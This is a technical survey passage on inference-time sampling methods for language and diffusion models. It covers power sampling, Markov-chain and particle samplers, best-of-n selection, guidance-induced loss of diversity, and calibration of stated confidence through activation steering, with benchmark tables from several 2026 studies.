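At α = 2, low temperature squares the probabilities of the first tokens A and B, which changes 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.36 and 0.16, so B's share is 0.16/0.52 = 31 percent. The power distribution squares the probabilities of complete answers. The three answers that start with A have probability 0.2 each and contribute 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, and the one that starts with B has probability 0.4 and contributes 0.16, so B's share is 0.16/0.28 = 57 percent. At α = 4, B's share is 16 percent under low temperature and 84 percent under the power distribution.

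Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, write the difference as a look-ahead factor. Under the power distribution, the probability of a next token is proportional to

p(token)^α × ζ(token),

where ζ is the sum of the α-th powers of the probabilities of all continuations after that token. Low temperature leaves out ζ. In the example, ζ is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 for A and 1 for B, which turns 0.36 and 0.16 into 0.12 and 0.16. The factor penalizes a token that leaves many possibilities open, and rewards one that leads to a single, confident continuation.

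A Metropolis-Hastings chain can correct low-temperature samples without computing ζ. If the chain proposes new answers at low temperature and restarts from the first token each time, it always accepts a move from A to B but accepts a move from B to A only a third of the time. B's share starts at 31 percent and rises to 45 percent after one step, 52 percent after two and 55 percent after three, so even this small example needs several steps. Ji and colleagues point out that a chain with too few steps inherits the bias of its low-temperature proposals.

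### Power sampling without a reward

Real answers have hundreds of tokens, so a chain started from a complete answer could take a very long time to reach the target. Karan and Du therefore build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, their sampler makes ten Metropolis-Hastings steps, each of which can restart anywhere in the text so far. They use α = 4 and propose new text at a temperature of 1/α, or 0.25.

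This was compared with models trained on mathematics problems using GRPO. Each score is the percentage of tasks solved with one answer per task. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
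| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct** | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics with the Qwen model and beat it on programming with both models. The programming comparison is biased toward power sampling, because GRPO had trained the models only on mathematics and had made Phi worse at programming. Still, the base models could clearly solve many problems that they usually failed in a single ordinary sample.

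Low temperature alone accounts for much of the improvement. On MATH500, it supplies 19.4 of the Qwen model's 25.2-point gain, and the chain adds the other 5.8. Two chain steps per block added 3 to 4 points over none, and increasing from two steps to ten added at most about the same amount.

Majority voting is also competitive with the Markov chain. Ji and colleagues tested a vote over 16 samples on three models and three benchmarks. The vote scored higher than the chain in four of the nine cases, lower in four, and the same in one. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 78.9 percent, higher than both the chain and GRPO. An advantage of the chain is that it returns one complete answer without needing to match it against others.

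Ji and colleagues also propose replacing the chain with an estimate of ζ. Their method takes eight promising candidates for the next stretch of text, continues each eight times, and uses the probabilities of those continuations to reweight the candidates. This is a form of value-guided decoding with the model's own log-probability as the reward. It beat the chain in all nine cases and ran much faster, though its lead on MATH500 was at most one point with the two Qwen models.

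### Growing several answers in parallel

A chain has to finish each revision before it can start the next. Particle sampling, also called sequential Monte Carlo, works on many partial answers at once. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, use it to target the power distribution:

1. Start 64 empty answers, or particles, with equal weights.
2. Extend each particle by one token, drawn from a proposal distribution q.
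3. Multiply each particle's weight by p(token)^α / q(token), which corrects for the difference between the proposal and the target.
4. Every 64 tokens, check whether a few particles hold most of the weight. If so, copy particles with high weights, drop those with low weights, and make all the weights equal again.
5. When every answer is complete, return one at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

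The check in step 4 uses the effective sample size, 1/ΣW², where the weights W sum to 1. Four particles with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it falls to 1.9 because one particle has most of the weight. Azizi and colleagues resample when the effective sample size drops below half the number of particles.

A temperature of 1/α is provably the best proposal for a sampler that doesn't look ahead. With this choice, the factor in step 3 is the sum of p(v)^α over all tokens v in the vocabulary, whichever token the particle draws. A particle's weight therefore depends only on how concentrated the next-token distribution is at each point along its path. At α = 4, a step where one token has probability 0.99 multiplies the weight by 0.96, while a step where two tokens each have probability 0.5 multiplies it by 0.125.

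The correction therefore comes late. In the example with tokens A and B, every particle has the same weight after the first token. At the second token, the sampler multiplies the weights of the A particles by 1/3 and leaves those of the B particles unchanged. Resampling can then copy the B particles, but only if at least one particle started with B.

Small differences in certainty also accumulate over hundreds of tokens until a few particles hold nearly all the weight. To slow this, Azizi and colleagues raise α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens and adjust the weights so that the final target stays the same. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the full method scored 76.2 percent, compared with 74.0 percent without the gradual increase and 72.6 percent without any resampling.

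The particle sampler was the most accurate training-free method in 13 of the 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks. Its margins over the Markov chain were often small, such as 71.5 percent compared with 70.6 percent on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B. Its main advantage is speed, because the particles run as a single batch.

### Particles for diffusion models

Power-SMC replaces one difficult target with a series of targets for longer and longer pieces of text. Azizi and colleagues note that this construction belongs to the general Feynman-Kac framework. Feynman-Kac steering applies the same idea to diffusion models, where the particles are partly denoised images and the target is usually the reward-tilted distribution.

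The sampler denoises several images, called particles, in parallel with the base model. Every few steps, it predicts the finished image from each noisy one and scores the prediction. One option is to multiply each particle's weight by exp(λ × the change in its predicted reward since the last check). If a particle's predicted reward starts at 0 and goes to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the three factors multiply to exp(0.9λ), which is the factor the tilted distribution applies to a final reward of 0.9.

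Errors in earlier predictions cancel out of this product, but they still affect which images survive. If the sampler drops an image because of a poor early prediction, that image can't be recovered later. Kim's finding that reward estimates are least accurate early in denoising therefore matters here as well as in gradient guidance. Unlike gradient guidance, the particle method doesn't need the score's gradient, so it can use a scorer that isn't differentiable.

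### Whether the samplers reach their targets

Both kinds of sampler are exact only with unlimited computation. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) conclude that, with realistic amounts of compute, power samplers don't reach the power distribution and instead search for likely text in a way that is largely insensitive to α.

The Markov chain ran for 400 steps, and its acceptance probabilities were compared with those of a greedy version that ignores how likely each proposal was. As α increased, the proposal term mattered less, and the chain stayed in the same high-probability regions for long stretches. This happens because the log-probabilities of alternative endings differ by tens of nats. If the base model proposes an ending of the same length that is 10 nats less likely than the current one, the chain accepts it with probability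 0.00005 at α = 2 and about 10⁻¹³ at α = 4. Both are effectively zero, so the exponent makes no practical difference.

Talwar and colleagues found that the particle sampler's effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end of the answer, the 64 particles shared only 6 distinct prefixes. Azizi and colleagues themselves report that about 14 of 64 particles typically survive each resampling, and these losses compound. Talwar and colleagues also plotted the log-probabilities of the finished samples for one MATH500 question. The samples fell in nearly the same narrow band at α = 1.5, 2 and 4, although the true power distribution should shift toward more likely answers as α rises. One question is weak evidence, but the collapse in effective sample size explains why the band would be so narrow.

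They then built a simple search to see how much of the accuracy gain it could reproduce. It runs 16 low-temperature samples and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four with the highest probability and copies them. On MATH500, it nearly matched the particle sampler:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
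| Best-of-n, average log-probability | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Keep the top four | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Particle sampler | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuned toward the power distribution | Failed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

The accuracy gains are therefore real, but they don't show that the sampler has reached its target distribution. The gains also depend on the task. On GPQA, the particle sampler did no better than ordinary sampling for either instruction-tuned model. Talwar and colleagues left the Markov chain out of their accuracy comparison, so their case against it is based on the acceptance and stagnation diagnostics.

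Talwar and colleagues also tested whether the power distribution would be a good target if a method could reach it. They fine-tuned each model to bring its output distribution as close as possible to the power distribution, and the last row of the table shows the results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with this fine-tuning than with any other method, scoring 41.0 percent on GPQA compared with 35.9 percent for ordinary sampling. Phi improved less than it did with the particle sampler. The base Qwen model began producing answers too short to be useful.

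This collapse follows from the target itself. Suppose a model has a 0.001 chance of stopping immediately, and otherwise writes one of a vast number of long answers, each with a probability of around 10⁻²⁷. At α = 2, the blank answer has a weight of 10⁻⁶, while all the long answers together have a weight of about 10⁻²⁷, so an exact sampler would almost always return the blank answer. Practical samplers avoid this problem partly because they fail to converge. On MATH500, answers from Karan and Du's chain were slightly longer than the base model's, averaging 679 tokens compared with 600.

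The evidence on α is less clear than the critique suggests. Karan and Du found the best accuracy at α = 4 but little change above 2, which fits the claim that results are insensitive to α. Ji and colleagues found that their method was sensitive to α, with the best results at 4 or 5 and worse ones at 8. These findings may be compatible, because α also controls how strongly a method favors likely tokens at each step, which can affect accuracy even when α barely affects the choice between complete answers.

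### Restarting at decision points

Choosing better restart points can bring a chain closer to its target. A model may choose induction in the first few tokens of a proof and use the next thousand to work out the details. Restarting at uniformly random points will mostly rewrite those details. If the model chooses its strategy at token 5 of 1,000, the chain needs about 200 attempts on average to restart early enough to change it.

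The sampler in the 2026 follow-up by Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, restarts more often where the entropy of the next-token distribution jumps. A jump suggests the model has several plausible ways to continue. The probability of restarting at a position is proportional to the size of the jump raised to the fourth power, and an extra term in the acceptance rule keeps the target distribution the same.

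To check that these jumps mark real decisions, Zhou and colleagues regenerated MATH500 solutions 16 times from each of several positions. When they restarted at the largest jumps, the number of distinct final answers was 63 percent of the number of attempts, compared with 47 percent at the smallest jumps. They also prove that, in an idealized tree of roughly equally likely reasoning paths, the number of steps needed grows with the number of decisions, whereas with uniform restarts it can grow with the number of tokens.

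The new rule beat uniform restarts in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.1 to 5.9 points. The largest gain was on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where accuracy rose from 73.1 to 79.0 percent. The new chain's answers were also more probable under the base model than those from uniform restarts. Both chains have the same target, so their answers would have the same distribution of probabilities if both had converged. At least one therefore had not converged, which supports the critique's diagnosis of the original sampler.

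However, the follow-up offers some evidence that best-of-n cannot replace power sampling. With roughly the same number of generated tokens, the new chain beat best-of-n with low-temperature candidates in five of six comparisons and best-of-n with ordinary candidates in all six. Best-of-n chose the answer with the highest average log-probability, the same rule that did well in Talwar and colleagues' tests.

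### Letting chains swap answers

Another variant runs several chains with different exponents. A chain with a low α moves easily between lines of reasoning, while one with a high α concentrates on likely answers but gets stuck. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, let neighboring chains exchange their current answers, a technique called parallel tempering. If the chains have exponents α₁ < α₂ and hold answers x₁ and x₂, they swap with probability

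min(1, exp[(α₂ − α₁)(log p(x₁) − log p(x₂))]).

The chains always swap answers if the more exploratory chain has the more likely one. If its answer has a log-probability 1 nat lower and the exponents are 2 and 4, they swap 14 percent of the time. The sampler already has both log-probabilities, so a swap requires no further model calls.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues also found an error in the implementation of Karan and Du's chain. After an answer becomes shorter, later revisions regenerate text only up to its new length, so the answer can never become longer again. They illustrate this with a model that, at each of two steps, either stops or continues with equal probability. At α = 2, the target distribution assigns a probability of two-thirds to stopping immediately. The faulty chain instead ends up with an immediate stop half the time and an unfinished one-token answer the other half,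 however long it runs. Letting every revision run to the same maximum length fixes the error.

With both changes, Qwen3-8B scored 88.0 percent on MATH500, compared with 82.2 percent using the original power sampler and 83.9 percent using ordinary sampling. The original sampler gave no benefit on this benchmark, probably because Qwen3-8B had already been trained extensively in reasoning.

Extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain. A single chain that generated as many tokens scored 85.6 percent, and a set of chains that never swapped scored 86.0. Swapping also raised accuracy on GPQA from 57.6 to 60.1 percent, and on competition mathematics by only one problem out of 60. These results show that better exploration improves accuracy, but they don't measure how close the samples come to the power distribution.

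These scores use a single answer, taken from the chain with the highest exponent when the chains swapped and from the chain with the highest total log-probability when they did not. A majority vote over all the swapping chains raised accuracy further, to 90.0 percent on MATH500 and 61.6 percent on GPQA. As with QAlign, returning only one answer loses some of the value of the full set these samplers produce.

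## Loss of diversity

Methods that make a model's outputs better usually also make them more alike. This is a problem for someone browsing pictures or generating training data, but not for a user who wants one correct proof. Studies use "diversity" for several quantities, and a method can preserve one while reducing another.

### Three quantities called diversity

Returned variety is how much the final outputs differ across many runs of the same prompt. For images, a common measure is the mean pairwise CLIP distance. CLIP is a network that turns each image into a list of numbers representing its content, and the measure averages the distance between these lists over all pairs of images.

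Pool variety is how much the candidates in a single run differ before the method chooses one. For a particle sampler, a simple measure is the number of distinct ancestors among the particles after resampling.

Reach is the number of modes a model can still produce, however rarely. Nobody can count the modes of a large model, so studies often use pass@k with a large k as a stand-in. If one draw succeeds on a prompt with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Suppose model A succeeds on two prompts with probabilities 0.9 and 0, and model B with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Averaged over both prompts, A leads 0.45 to 0.20 with one draw, but B leads 0.91 to 0.50 with 16 draws, because more draws never help A with the second prompt.

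Pass@k doesn't measure how much the successful samples differ from one another. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, compared the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a faster model trained to imitate it. On three prompts that both models got right every time, the mean pairwise CLIP distance between Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's images was 2.5 to 3.4 times that between the faster model's images.

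### What selection keeps

Under best-of-n, the returned output's quantile u in the base score distribution has density n u^(n−1), so a fraction 1 − (1 − s)^n of returned outputs come from the top fraction s of base scores. At n = 64, 47 percent come from the top 1 percent and 96 percent from the top 5 percent. The variety of returned outputs therefore falls to roughly the variety within that top 5 percent.

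Best-of-n sampling can still return many different answers. If a base model has a million equally likely answers, all with different scores, best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats from the base model, which lowers the entropy of the returned answer by the same amount. The result is as unpredictable as a uniform choice among about 42,000 answers. For large n, this effective number of answers is roughly e/n of the original number.

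How varied the answers from best-of-n seem depends on what high-scoring answers have in common. If the score is unrelated to whether a story is set in a city or the countryside, best-of-n leaves the mix of settings unchanged at any n. But even a weak relation shifts it. Suppose the base model writes equal numbers of both, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread. If city stories average half a standard deviation higher, best-of-64 returns a city story about 77 percent of the time. With a difference of a full standard deviation, the figure is 93 percent.

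Modes with ordinary scores almost disappear from the returned outputs. Best-of-64 makes an output with the median score more than 10¹⁷ times less likely than under the base model. The pool of 64 candidates keeps the base model's diversity because each is still an independent sample from that model. Showing the user several candidates recovers variety that is lost when only the highest-scoring one is returned.

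Ties and coarse scores also help preserve variety in the returned outputs. Suppose a test suite only passes or fails each program, and 10 percent of the base model's outputs pass. Best-of-64 returns a passing program 99.9 percent of the time, but the passing programs keep the relative odds they had under the base model. No program becomes more than 10 times as likely, however many candidates the method draws. Without ties, a program can become up to n times as likely when the method draws n candidates.

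Picking a tied candidate at random has the same effect as taking the first, since the order of independent draws is arbitrary. Breaking ties with a finer score, such as Kwok and colleagues' average of possible grades, removes the protection that ties give against loss of diversity.

### How guidance favors one mode

In Pfrommer and colleagues' solution for clustered images, the pull toward the zero-noise image comes from the variance of the starting noise. If that variance were γ, the guidance strength, the clusters would keep their original shares. The sampler uses a variance of 1 instead, so starting points near zero come up too often, and so do the images they lead to.

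For two well-separated clusters in one dimension, their solution implies a simple formula. If the smaller cluster has share π without guidance, its share with guidance is

Φ(√γ Φ⁻¹(π)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A share of 40 percent falls to 31 percent at γ = 4 and 19 percent at γ = 12. An even split stays even, because zero noise then lies exactly on the border between the clusters.

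Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that guidance, however strong, never concentrates images more tightly than a bell curve with the spread of one original cluster. This limit does not guarantee each mode a minimum share of the images. In the example with two unequal clusters, the smaller one's share tends to zero as γ grows.

One experiment tested the predicted direction of collapse on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model. Each prompt had two modes that were almost equally common without guidance, such as a subject facing left or right. The model generated images from the same 512 starting noises at each guidance strength, and a vision-language model labeled the mode of each image. Starting from zero noise often produced corrupted pictures, so the favored mode was identified by removing only the low-frequency part of the noise, which sets the layout. The share of images in that mode grew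 with guidance, but some images in the other mode remained even when guidance was strong.

Guidance can also reduce the number of prompts a model can solve when given many samples. Wang and colleagues generated 256 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at guidance strengths of 1, 3.5 and 7, and scored how well each image matched its prompt. Strength 7 scored best with one image per prompt. As they selected the best image from larger sets, strength 3.5 soon overtook strength 7, and eventually strength 1 did too. Stronger guidance increased both the number of prompts the model solved reliably and the number it never solved. Part of the increase in unsolved prompts may come from visual artifacts that the automatic judge rejects, rather than from missing modes.

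The loss may not matter at moderate budgets. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tried guidance strengths of 1, 2.5, 4.5 and 7 on the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and selected the best of 16 images with a vision-language model. Strength 7 did best, although 4.5 was almost as good. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Bhatnagar used different measures to select images and to judge them, so the selection could miss some of the rare successes that weaker guidance makes available.

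### Steered text and optimized prompts

Activation steering causes a similar loss of diversity. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, used it to produce examples of bad answers for training classifiers, since safety-trained models rarely write such answers on their own. They steered two OLMo-2 language models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, toward toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source text. For each model and behavior, they tried four ways of computing the steering vector at ten strengths, which gave 320 sets of answers in total.

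Variety across a set of answers was measured by how much a compression program could shrink it, since repetitive text compresses better. Variety fell as steering grew stronger in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, with correlations as strong as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy on the smaller model, where the correlation was +0.73. Variety of vocabulary within single answers declined much less, so someone reading one answer at a time might not notice the loss. Each set covered 100 different prompts, so the measure reflects sameness across a dataset rather than across repeated runs of one prompt.

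Deshpande and colleagues then trained detectors on data in which steered answers replaced the original bad examples. Only 41 of 136 steering configurations (30 percent) produced a better detector than bad answers from prompting did. Of these, 31 were for unfaithfulness and none were for toxicity.

For unfaithfulness, the detectors did best at moderate steering strengths, but it is unclear how much of this is due to diversity. When the steering covered every layer, answer coherence alone had a correlation of 0.60 with detector quality, while scores combining steering success, coherence and diversity had correlations of at most 0.27. In a smaller set of runs that steered one layer, the combined scores had correlations of 0.62 to 0.65. Strong steering damages both coherence and diversity, so correlations like these can't easily separate their effects.

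Few experiments have measured how optimized prompts affect diversity. The tic-tac-toe experiment measured it directly, and a GEPA prompt made the games far less varied, but the experiment covered only one narrow task. *The Price of Format* (2025) offers indirect evidence from handwritten prompts. It compares a plain task description with the chat templates that normally surround a user's message. The plain description gave the most varied answers, and even a minimal dialogue format reduced variety. Templates also lowered the entropy of the next-token distribution over the first 50 tokens of answers to 128 instructions.

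Prompt optimizers often add structure, such as exact output formats and step-by-step procedures, so their prompts may narrow the output in the same way. The usual selection rule does not prevent this. For example, the optimizer in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) chooses among revised prompts by their accuracy on validation examples, so a prompt that leads to the same correct solution every time scores as well as one that leads to many different correct solutions.

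### Power sampling compared with reinforcement learning

Most diversity results for power sampling compare it with reinforcement learning. Azizi and colleagues drew up to 16 answers to each MATH500 problem with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For the model trained with GRPO, pass@k leveled off near 90 percent after seven or eight answers. Both their particle sampler Power-SMC and Karan and Du's Markov chain reached about 98 percent. Karan and Du found in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the chain's pass rate at high k matched the base model's, so power sampling made the first answer more accurate without changing the share of problems solved in many attempts.

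The particle sampler also shows why pool variety and reach need separate measures. Resampling drops most of its 64 particles, so the pool within a run has little variety. Its pass@16 is still high because each of the 16 answers comes from an independent run with its own particles. Those 16 answers take 1,024 particles in total, while GRPO's take only 16 draws, so the curves do not compare the methods at equal compute.

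Ji and colleagues measured how often answers repeated across eight attempts at each of 100 MATH500 problems. The duplicate-answer rate was 58.3 percent for low-temperature sampling, 62.5 percent for their power sampler and 83.3 percent for GRPO. Correct answers to the same problem match, so duplicates aren't necessarily bad. But GRPO is only about 3 points more accurate than their sampler on this benchmark, so accuracy alone does not explain GRPO's higher duplicate rate.

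These results may not describe the power distribution itself. Azizi and colleagues take the two samplers' nearly identical pass@k curves as confirmation that both target the same distribution, but Talwar and colleagues argue that the samplers fall short of that target. If they are right, the diversity is a property of the samplers as people run them rather than of the power distribution, and a sampler that came closer to its target might return less varied answers.

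Reinforcement learning can also increase the number of prompts a model solves in a practical number of attempts. Bhatnagar compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained by reinforcement learning to get the number, color and position of objects right. The test used 398 new prompts, with up to 128 images per prompt from each model. The trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved 3 that the trained model did not. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved ten of the 20, so for those ten, training had made very rare successes common enough to find in fewer attempts.

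### Comparing the families at equal reward

These studies do not show whether shifting or selection loses less variety for the same gain in quality, because the methods they compare usually differ in both variety and quality. For example, low-temperature sampling produced slightly less repetition than Ji and colleagues' power sampler, but it was also about 7 points less accurate on MATH500.

A fair test would use one model, one set of prompts and one scorer. It would run best-of-n with several values of n and a shifting method at several strengths, repeating every setting many times on each prompt. Plotting average reward against mean pairwise distance would give a curve for each method, and the method with the larger distance at a given reward preserves more variety. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) compares reinforcement learning methods in this way, using entropy to measure variety. Its adaptive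 sampling method keeps entropy higher than GRPO does at the same reward.

Theory only partly predicts how much diversity each method loses. Best-of-n selection has nearly the lowest possible KL divergence from the base model for its win rate, but a low divergence means only that the output stays close to the base model's, including any repetitiveness. If a base model tells the same joke 98 percent of the time, leaving it unchanged gives a divergence of zero and almost no variety.

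Exact tilting does not maximize variety at a given reward. In Dandapanthula and Boffi's Gaussian example, with the target two standard deviations from the base mean, one-particle guidance at x = 1 keeps 14 percent of the original variance, while an exact tilt with the same average reward keeps 11 percent. Greater variety requires an objective that scores the whole distribution instead of individual samples, as Howard and Nüsken propose in *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (2026).

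*Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) comes closest to a fair test. Its method denoises several images in parallel. At a few intermediate steps, it predicts the finished version of each image, finds the one with the highest predicted reward, and pulls the others toward it. The paper compares this guidance with particle resampling on Stable Diffusion 1.5, varying the number of guided steps for guidance and the reward weight λ for resampling. At equal reward, guidance consistently kept a larger pairwise CLIP distance among the images, because it moves them gradually instead of deleting some and copying others.

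That result favors shifting over one kind of selection, but the guidance also relies on selection, since it uses best-of-n to choose its target. The comparison measures variety among images that a method generates together, not across separate runs. It also omits independent rounds of best-of-n, whose winners come from separate pools and are never copies of one another.

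## Calibration

Calibration has two meanings for a generative model. It can mean that outputs occur as often as they should, for example, that simulated survey respondents hold each opinion as often as real people do. It can also mean that a system's confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time.

### Voting and output frequencies

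Suppose a model answers a question "yes" 60 percent of the time and "no" 40 percent. A majority vote over 25 samples returns "yes" if at least 13 of them are "yes", which happens about 85 percent of the time. With 101 samples, the figure is 98 percent. Voting raises the probability of whichever answer is already more likely, but it adds no information about the question.

Suppose a model answers "yes" in 60 percent of its samples, and a majority vote returns "yes" 85 percent of the time. Voting then raises accuracy from 60 to 85 percent if "yes" is right, but lowers it from 40 to 15 percent if "no" is right. In practice, the gain often outweighs the loss, partly because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters solved 20.9 percent of grade-school mathematics problems with one sample and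 45.5 percent with majority voting.

The same amplification is harmful when the user needs accurate frequencies. Suppose 60 percent of a population supports a policy, and a model reproduces that split exactly. If a researcher simulates 1,000 respondents and records the majority answer from 25 samples for each, about 850 will support the policy instead of 600. The error is visible only in the total, because each response is plausible. Shifting methods can cause the same problem. Sampling the one-word answer at a temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities before renormalizing, which raises support to 69 percent.

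Selection can also correct frequencies. If the population is evenly split but 60 percent of the model's answers are "yes", keeping every "no" and a random two-thirds of the "yes" answers gives an even split. However, this requires knowing in advance how the population is split, which is usually what the simulation is supposed to estimate.

### The probability of the returned answer

In the voting example, 0.60 is the probability that the model generates "yes" and 0.85 is the probability that the system returns it. Neither is necessarily the probability that "yes" is right.

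How easily a developer can compute the probability of returning an answer depends on the method. For a vote between a few short answers, the model's probabilities are enough. If the model reasons before answering, each answer's probability is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it, so the developer has to estimate it from samples. For best-of-n, the developer also needs the share of base outputs that score lower, which they can estimate from a large scored sample. For a tilted or power distribution, the developer would need the normalizing constant Z, and the result would still be the answer's probability under the target distribution, not the probability that a practical sampler returns it.

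Steering and token-by-token guidance have an advantage here. Multiplying the modified model's token probabilities gives the exact probability of the returned text.

A simple formula also exists for a checker that accepts or rejects each candidate, a case that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes. Let p be the probability that a candidate is right, τ the probability that the checker accepts a right candidate, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The checker then accepts a random candidate with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system returns the first accepted candidate, the probability that it returns a right answer within N draws is

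(τp/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

The bracket is the chance that the checker accepts at least one candidate, and τp/s is the share of accepted candidates that are right. With p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, eight draws give a success rate of 77 percent, and more draws cannot raise it above 79 percent. An accepted answer is right with probability 0.79, so the system should report 0.79 as its confidence, even though the model's own success rate is 0.3. The values of p, τ and f can all vary between tasks, so a calculation from their averages can be wrong. The formula doesn't apply to a system that returns the candidate with the highest score.

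### Measuring confidence

Two common measures compare confidence with accuracy, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

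A system that is right 70 percent of the time and always states 70 percent confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.21. A system with the same accuracy that states 100 percent confidence for every right answer and 0 percent for every wrong one also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is zero.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, an internal confidence signal, and agreement among repeated samples. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) ranged from 0.036 to 0.043, too close to distinguish. But agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, so it was much better at separating answers that were likely to be right from those that were not. Although the ECE comparison used somewhat different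 questions for each signal, the results suggest that drawing several candidates can provide a useful confidence estimate even if the system returns only one.

### Steering stated confidence

Language models often state high confidence in wrong answers. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this with activation steering. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

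To find an overconfidence direction, they took wrong answers that the model had rated highly and replaced each one in the prompt with the correct answer. They kept the cases where this sharply lowered an internal measure of confidence. They identified the ten network components that contributed most to the drop and, for each component, averaged the difference in activations between the original and edited prompts. During the confidence rating, they subtracted this average difference, multiplied by a strength α. The model had already given its answer, so steering could not change its accuracy.

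On PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, the results were:

| Strength α | Qwen, ECE | Qwen, Brier | Llama, ECE | Llama, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Steering improved calibration a great deal up to a strength of about 0.5 or 0.6, then stopped helping or made it worse. For Llama, going from 0.5 to 0.6 improved the ECE but worsened the Brier score. This is probably because stronger steering brought average confidence closer to average accuracy but removed some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. The best strength varied by setting. On MMLU, Llama's ECE fell from 0.171 without steering to 0.074 at a strength of 0.8, and was still falling.

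A control experiment suggests why more steering doesn't keep helping. Replacing the model's answer with the correct one lowered the internal confidence measure by 8.5, and replacing it with another plausible but wrong answer lowered it almost as much, by 7.7. The direction therefore seems to track the model's commitment to the answer it just gave rather than whether that answer is true. Subtracting it corrects a general bias toward high confidence but can't identify which answers should get lower confidence.

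Platt scaling, a much simpler method, corrected that bias better than steering did. It fits a curve that converts stated confidence into a probability, using answers already marked right or wrong. Its ECE was lower in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report (for example, 0.016 versus 0.103 for Qwen on NQOpen), even though the steering figures come from whichever of several strengths did best on the test data, which favors steering. Zhao and colleagues present steering as evidence about how models produce confidence, not as a replacement for such methods.

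Steering can do more if its strength depends on the question. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports that one direction in a model's activations predicts accuracy and another, nearly at right angles to it, predicts stated confidence. Steering along the confidence direction moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65 percent down to 23 or up to 99.

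One method first estimates a model's accuracy from its activations, then steers its stated confidence to match. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The model gave its confidence rating in a separate run, because steering confidence while it was solving the problem made its answers less accurate.

### Steering the decision to answer

Confidence can also affect whether a model answers at all. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four answers and a fifth option to abstain. To help separate confidence from accuracy, they built a steering vector from 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. In 25 of the 50, its confidence in the best answer was far above its confidence in abstaining, and in the other 25 the two were close.

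They then added the vector or its opposite at one layer while the model answered 500 new questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest settings gave these results:

| | Toward low confidence | Toward high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy when answering | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right answers, share of all questions | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 13.7% | 43.1% |

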